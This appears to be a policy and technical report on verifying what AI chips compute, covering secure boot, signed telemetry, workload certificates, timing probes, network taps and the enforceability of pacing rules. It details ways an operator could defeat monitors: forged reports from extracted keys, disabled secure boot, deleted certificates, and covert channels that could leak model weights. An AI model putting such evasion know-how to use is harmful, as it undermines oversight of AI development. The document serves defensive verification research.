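Weight snapshots, signed hashes and telemetry all depend on firmware and keys inside chips that the prover owns. A prover that can replace the firmware or copy a signing key can forge any report, and the signature will still look genuine. The verifier can demand better protection inside the chip, or gather evidence that depends less on the chip.

### What secure boot has to guarantee

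A chip with secure boot starts in stages. A small program that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. These checks are reliable only if nobody can change the first program or sign unapproved software.

Baker and colleagues set two conditions for relying on the chip's report. The prover must not be able to secretly disable or undermine secure boot, physically or through software. The chip must also hold a private key that the prover cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence, so that the approved software can sign its reports.

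These conditions require a chip to be tamper-evident, meaning that altering it leaves traces, but not tamper-proof, meaning that it resists alteration. The verifier therefore has to inspect a random sample of chips for traces. Tamper evidence is enough against a prover who wants to appear compliant, as long as inspectors can reach the chips, but it does not help with a secret cluster that they never visit. For that case, Baker and colleagues describe chips that refuse to run forbidden work, which would have to be tamper-proof, and say that the technical problems are still major.

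The approved firmware also has to stay in place between checks. Chips often let their owner switch secure boot off, so a prover could load approved firmware for an inspection and something else the next day. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- a firmware update that removes the off switch
- a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware
- requests for attestation at random times, with a short deadline
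- an electricity meter that shows whether the chip has run without a break

Manufacturers have tried to remove the off switch, but their versions had exploitable flaws. The firmware also reports on itself, so malicious startup code could hide itself. To rule that out, the verifier might have to take a few chips apart and scan the memory that holds the code.

### Telemetry that an operator cannot forge

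Rahman and Tajdari tested their training classifier on genuine counter readings. An operator who controls all the software on a machine could supply false ones, so they list three things that the hardware must provide:

1. **A protected read path.** The monitoring program must take the readings from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected area at the edge of the GPU's firmware.
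2. **Signed and fresh readings.** The chip signs the readings with a key held in hardware, so that nobody can substitute those of a permitted job on their way to the verifier. A nonce stops the operator from sending old readings again.
3. **Attested monitoring software.** The chip's signed report must cover the monitoring program, the classifier and the code that computes its features. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

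All three depend on the chip's firmware and keys, so one serious flaw there could defeat them all. They also guarantee only that the readings are real, so the classifier can still miss well-disguised training.

### How secure today's chips are

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust. Part of the problem is how companies design them. Security can make chips slower and delay their release, and customers pay for speed. Companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and those that pay for reports of serious hardware flaws seldom offer more than $100,000. NVIDIA said it had no programme that pays for such reports.

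NVIDIA's GPUs also lacked a separate block dedicated to security, which many of the interviewed experts thought would help. But one interviewee said that researchers had broken every such block they had obtained. However, publicly known ways of bypassing secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

Other problems would remain even if companies tried harder. A verifier may distrust the firms that designed and made the chip, especially in an agreement between the United States and China. The prover controls the building where the chip runs. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, so fixing one could mean replacing millions of chips. These problems are worst for on-chip checks because the same chip does the work and the checking, so any security improvement has to wait for a new AI chip.

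Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors. In some cases they could forge the reports a verifier would rely on, as *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed. The vendors' replies to earlier work of this kind are discouraging. Intel said in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such physical attacks remained out of scope for its products. For the same reason, AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reported that the same research also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation. NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks too, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). AMD did assign an official vulnerability number in response to *SKYFALL*, which describes a flaw privileged software can exploit.

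A verifier has most reason to fear the attacks that the vendors exclude, because the suspect owns the datacentre. Excluding those attacks makes sense for a customer who rents a machine in a guarded datacentre.

A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine, so Li and colleagues tied each report to one encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven methods of doing this, and none reliably prevented the connection from ending at a different, compromised machine. Li and colleagues' protection may therefore be weaker than their tests suggested. A working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, is adding formal verification to its own method.

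### Certificates for everything a chip runs

If the verifier can trust secure boot, the chip can do more than report its weights. Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, in which the system software signs a statement of what the chip ran:

1. The prover declares whether a job is training or inference and where its weights and data will be.
2. The system software checks this while the job runs, or signs a log that the verifier can test later on a trusted cluster.
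3. The software signs a certificate that ties the result to the model, data and code that produced it.

A certificate could record that particular code and data produced a model, or that a particular model wrote a text. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software. But a prover might hand over the certificates for permitted work and delete the one for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to detect a missing certificate.

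The chip can count its certificates, as it would snapshots, in storage whose value can only increase, for example by burning tiny fuses.

A chip without such storage can keep its certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier gives the chip a password at startup and asks for it back later. If the chip still has the password, it has not restarted, and the certificates should still be there.

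Each certificate can also include the chip-hours that the job used, so that deleting a certificate leaves a gap in the compute accounting. This check can fail if the prover runs its chips above their rated speed and uses the time saved for something else.

Finally, chips could limit their own functions unless the verifier regularly acknowledges their certificates, an arrangement called offline licensing.

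A prover could also connect chips that issue no certificates to chips that do, and run the forbidden work on the unmonitored ones. To prevent this, each chip could refuse to work with neighbours that cannot prove they run the approved software, or the certificate could list every chip in the cluster. Like the count and the password, these defences work only if the prover has not extracted the signing key.

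### Timing an untrusted chip

Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that is reliable even when neither the GPU nor its host computer can be trusted. Their verifier sends the chip a problem and measures how long the answer takes. A chip busy with something else returns the answer late, regardless of what its firmware reports.

One of their problems is a hash puzzle, in which the chip has to find an input x such that

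H(x) < target

The chip can find a valid answer only by trying inputs until one works. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p tries on average, and the verifier can check the answer with one hash. If hidden work takes up 20 percent of the chip's hashing speed, the average answer takes 25 percent longer. The time for a single answer varies widely by chance, so the verifier has to average many of them. With 100 answers, the average is still uncertain by about 10 percent.

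The researchers tried four kinds of problem while language models ran on the same chip.

| Problem | What it tests | Effect of a language model on the same chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | General-purpose cores and memory | On a T4, an older GPU, a model using 9 gigabytes delayed answers more than one using 2 gigabytes | More power, slower text generation |
| Long chain of squarings, each needing the last | General-purpose cores over an unbroken period | Delays on the T4 depended on how much the model used those cores | More power, slower text generation |
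| Matrix multiplication puzzle | The units that do most of the arithmetic in AI | Larger models caused longer delays on an H100 | More power and memory |
| Memory challenge | Whether the verifier's data is still in the chip's fast memory | A model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the data out, and the answer came late | 60 gigabytes of memory, almost no power or speed |

The memory challenge gave the clearest result. The verifier first fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, it sends new random numbers, which the chip must combine with the stored data in a hash that needs fast access to all of it. If the prover has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the chip must fetch it over a slower link. In 550 tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time.

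This evidence does not depend on the chip's keys, but it reveals very little about what the chip is doing. A late answer could come from hidden training or from a busier declared job. The memory challenge also leaves 20 gigabytes free, which is probably enough for adapter training on a model with a few billion weights. Monfared and colleagues accept that a second chip of the same type could answer in place of the tested chip, so a verifier would have to challenge all of the prover's chips at once. They did not set detection thresholds or measure error rates, and they describe the probes as indicators of use rather than proof.

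### Instruments that belong to the verifier

The verifier can also attach its own instruments, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe, whose readings false firmware cannot fake. Baker and colleagues expect undeclared work to make declared jobs appear to run too slowly, use too much power, or produce signals of the wrong shape, though none of these signs would identify the model.

A foreign instrument inside a datacentre also worries the prover, because it could hide equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, published design. The prover would scan every device, take a random sample apart, and limit what the devices can send out. The verifier would put the devices in tamper-evident cases and inspect some of them.

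Taps on the network cables between chips would reveal far more, including the data and code that the chips exchange, but they could store only random samples of the traffic. Data moves between servers at roughly 100 gigabytes a second, so one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are around ten times faster, and fitting a tap there would be very hard.

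Taps can also conflict with the chip's own protection, because the protected mode that lets a GPU sign a report about itself may encrypt the traffic between chips. The prover would then have to reveal the encryption keys to computers it oversees, or leave the protected mode off during normal work.

### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, move the check to the edge of the datacentre. Their gateway hashes all the data that crosses any cable to the outside world. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility that tests whether the declared work explains it.

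Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the prover a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier. The prover can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the gateway is sending nothing else.

The gateway also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic. Network packets contain fields whose values are arbitrary, so the gateway overwrites these with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If either side chose the random numbers, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two:

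shared value = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ compares the numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot control the result.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI's own answers, where rounding differences leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In the worst case, for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs,

0.1 × 2,000 tokens per second × 200,000 GPUs = 40 million bits per second

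which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate of more than 200 days from Rinberg and colleagues assumes the same leak per token, but a much smaller flow of text. Making re-runs match bit for bit could close most of this gap.

A boundary gateway covers every chip behind it, including chips with false firmware and chips that the prover has not declared. It makes the results of hidden training hard to get out but does not detect the training directly, so a prover willing to leave a forbidden model inside the building could still train one. The design also does not limit data that the prover brings in secretly, and it assumes that guards and sensors have ruled out all other communication, including radio. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the design in hardware. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers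 for a few months.

### A system without trusted chips

Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines several of these methods. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, advises researchers to give low priority to developing chips that rival states could both trust. Engineers who worked on nuclear treaties spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI accelerators are far more complex, and tampering during manufacture can be nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

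In the proposed system, network taps surround groups of accelerators, with as few as a few hundred in a group. The taps hash the traffic in and out, and the prover keeps the data and a record of what each part was. When the verifier challenges a random sample, the data for that sample goes to a sealed room in the prover's building. The room contains at least three computers from different suppliers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each computer re-runs the declared work, and no result leaves the room unless they all agree.

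These computers can hand the heavy arithmetic to ordinary, untrusted GPUs. The trusted part gives the GPU the inputs but not the answer the prover claimed, so a compromised GPU can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation to match it.

Cankaya also suggests wiping memory to find or remove hidden data. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data that the prover cannot compress, then asks for randomly chosen pieces, which the machine has to return by a deadline. A machine that has kept other data has no room for all of the random data, so it has to fetch some pieces from elsewhere. Reading its own memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. Nobody has shown that a probe on the network can measure this difference. Wiping the fast memory of a whole group of machines would take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives would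 take hours, during which the chips could do no other work.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. An existing system takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya estimates that 100 GPUs working on proofs could check about 11,000 requests a day from a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. Because the fleet would handle 17 billion requests a day, nearly five million of them could still be violations. The calculation covers only requests that the prover has recorded.

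The system could identify each piece of declared work in far more detail than a power meter, and it would not depend on the keys inside the AI chips. However, it would need heavy physical security, including guards or cameras to monitor everyone who enters the datacentre and sensors to detect hidden radio signals. Checking large training runs would require a much larger perimeter or taps on the fastest internal links, and engineers do not yet know whether such taps would work at scale.

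Even a working system would sometimes produce mismatches, because a faulty memory cell or a software bug can make a re-run disagree with the record. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every error as cheating, and that a prover could blame cheating on malfunctions if the verifier excused every error. The two sides would have to test the system together to learn how often it fails, and agree in advance on what happens after a mismatch.

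## Which rules could these checks enforce today?

Each method gives evidence about only one kind of claim, so a regulator has to choose the rule and the check together. The table lists four likely rules and the best-suited check for each. "Built in" means chips on sale already have the feature, "prototype" means researchers have tried it on real hardware, and "proposal" means nobody has built the whole system.

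| Rule | Check | Readiness | Overhead | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a threshold | Weight snapshots, plus re-running parts of the training transcript | Proposal, though researchers have built some components | Minutes to hours of pauses a day for a run on 10,000 chips; the verifier repeats about 3 percent of the computation | Hashes, perhaps the distances between checkpoints, and a pass or fail |
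| No fine-tuning of a registered model | Power or telemetry classifier on every chip | Prototype, tested on single servers | No slowdown; current probes need access to every machine | Whether a chip is training, and the rhythm of its work |
| A datacentre for inference only | Declared-work check | Prototype, tested on one chip | No slowdown; new recordings for each new kind of work | The list of declared jobs, and perhaps their code |
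| No deployment of unregistered weights | Signed hash from protected hardware | Hardware built in, hashing software a prototype | Under 7 percent for the protected mode, plus about an hour to hash a terabyte | Hashes of the weights and software, and the code it has to approve |

The rule on registered weights is the closest to being enforceable, at least for machines that the prover has declared. But customers cannot yet request the evidence, a signed report. According to *Beyond Training*, none of the AI services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon provided one in 2026. The paper attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists.

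An inference-only rule is realistic for a datacentre that serves a few models. Slow network links could help enforce it, but they are weaker evidence of compliance than they once were. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one run, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Ansari thinks limits on a cluster's outside connections are feasible fairly soon, but considers limits built into the chips speculative.

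To enforce a training threshold today, regulators would have to rely mostly on business records. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. They don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can split a run between providers. BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, and according to one analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory disguise that run as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations. The H100 has counters for the operations it performs, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Tamper-resistant counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread.

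A ban on fine-tuning is the hardest rule to enforce because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training, and anyone with the weights can do it on a few chips elsewhere. A classifier could help enforce a narrower rule, such as no fine-tuning on a particular set of servers, though it would be least reliable at detecting adapter training mixed with inference.

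### How much judgement is in the ratings

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings are one person's reading of published work. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Classified or company research may be further ahead than the published work.

Ansari rated workload classification as deployable where operators cooperate, partly because an earlier classifier had recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model types. Ansari rated it near-term where operators try to evade it, noting that nobody had tested evasion systematically. Several teams have since done so, and their results support keeping the two ratings separate.

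*Beyond Training*, Ansari's September taxonomy, applies the same scale to 20 mechanisms for governing inference. This time a second person re-rated seven of them, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 for exact matches only. The agreement is reasonable, but seven ratings are too few to support firm conclusions.

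The labels can also mislead. In the September paper, "currently deployable" means that a commercial product supplies the technical basis, which is far short of a check that works on a dishonest operator. Ansari rated signed reports of inference in protected hardware "near-term", or roughly two to three years. Across 12 combinations of an adversary's role and resources, he judged that check adequate against two, partly adequate against six and inadequate against one, while three did not apply. In April, a similar use of protected hardware was rated as needing research, mainly because the available version did not yet cover many GPUs working together. The two ratings are compatible, because serving a model is easier to protect than a frontier training run.

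### Is the line between training and inference losing its use?

Most of these checks assume that training is what makes a model more capable. Ansari warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for rules, and reinforcement learning shows why. Suppose that a forward pass over one attempt at a task takes one unit of chip time. Training on that attempt takes about three units. Writing it token by token takes three to five, because generation uses the hardware less efficiently, as Rinberg and colleagues noted. If the developer generates k attempts for each one it trains on, and each takes g units to write, the share of chip time that goes to generation is

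g · k / (g · k + 3)

With k = 1, inference would use 50 to 63 percent of the project's chips. If the developer discards half of the attempts, so that k = 2, it would use 67 to 77 percent. These estimates are rough and leave out the work of scoring the attempts, but they suggest that inference could use most of the chips.

Models can also gain ability at run time. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design but only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference during use. The second model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but it is hard to dispute that computation at run time can reduce the training a capability needs.

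No matter how a developer produces its training data, updating weights at scale requires some chips to run the backward passes and optimizer updates that power classifiers are designed to detect. Reinforcement learning also requires the developer to keep sending new weights to the chips that generate attempts, and each new version has a different hash.

A datacentre that generates attempts for reinforcement learning might pass an inference-only check but fail a check for registered weights. A regulator could catch much more by enforcing both rules than by enforcing either alone. Together they would still miss a registered model that writes training data for a different model, or updates that arrive as an adapter outside the registered hash.

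The reply seems stronger for rules about what happens on particular chips. The argument about run-time computing seems stronger for rules meant to limit what AI can do, because a frozen model can become more useful without any training for the checks to detect.

Better evidence could settle much of this. Developers could disclose how they divide chip time between generating text and updating weights. Researchers could give a frozen model 10 or 100 times more computing at run time and compare the gain with that from spending the same chip time on training. If the frozen model gained as much, training limits would lose much of their value. Researchers could also test whether a probe can distinguish generation for reinforcement learning from ordinary customer traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded fine-tuning and prompt processing, but no reinforcement learning. If a probe can't tell the two apart,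 only the weights or the network traffic can reveal the difference.

### What the law requires in December 2026

No law or international agreement in force appears to require chip-level checks on training. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. Those duties are mainly to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which a company can do without letting anyone measure its chips.

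Many people in the AI industry think the tools for stronger rules do not exist yet. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter stating that the world currently lacks tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these "technical and governance tools" (Willison, 2026). In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

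Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has emphasized human evaluators more than chip-level checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and described this as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Banks already have supervisors of this kind. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September, advocated similar steps.

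An evaluator inside a company can read training logs and ask why a job is running, which a power meter can't do. But this works only where a company or government lets evaluators in. The September essay also called for coordination with authoritarian governments, and acknowledged that their compliance would be difficult to verify. Chip-level checks would add the most in those countries. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

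Amodei's November proposals for legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the government could block a training run inside a company, and that Amodei now prefers limits based on a model's capabilities to limits on computation. Chips cannot measure capabilities, but under such a law, a signed hash could show that the model in use is the one the evaluators tested, and training checks could help show that a blocked run had really stopped.

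The speed limit would be harder to check. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rule restricts how people use a model, so a power classifier would detect only ordinary inference. A signed report could show that the new model was running, but the verifier would need to see the requests to know whether the model was writing a customer's software or designing its successor.

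Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. This delay seems better suited to a training check, since pre-training occupies many chips for a long time. But Amodei does not want to halt all training, so a verifier would have to distinguish the postponed run from permitted ones. A training transcript might show the difference, but a power signal is unlikely to.

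The chip-level requirement closest to becoming law may be location verification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports a chip security bill. The version introduced in Congress in 2025 would require this of exported chips. A chip can verify its location by replying to trusted servers. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, its delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. Such a system could help find smuggled chips, but it would not show what they compute.

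Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows how pacing would work, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless somebody develops enforcement methods now. Ansari advises governments to fund the research before passing laws that depend on it, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. Both arguments seem right, and both are reasons to test these checks.

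### Pilots

Two pilots are under way, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is attaching network taps to a rack of H200 GPUs and re-running recorded work to see whether the outputs match. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the checks there, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The team's attacks could fill a large gap in the 2026 experiments, where researchers mostly wrote the disguises themselves.

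Amodo gives three examples of claims a verifier might check: that chips do only inference, that a served model has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. The firm wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

Publicly funded computing centres could provide data on a larger scale. Under one proposal, they would publish telemetry from training and inference runs, labelled with what the chips were doing. Switzerland's Alps cluster has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips and trains Apertus, an open model, so its operators have fewer commercial secrets to protect. The volunteers would mostly be organisations nobody suspects, and an operator can forge its own counters. The data would still let researchers measure false alarms on thousands of chips doing varied, legitimate work.
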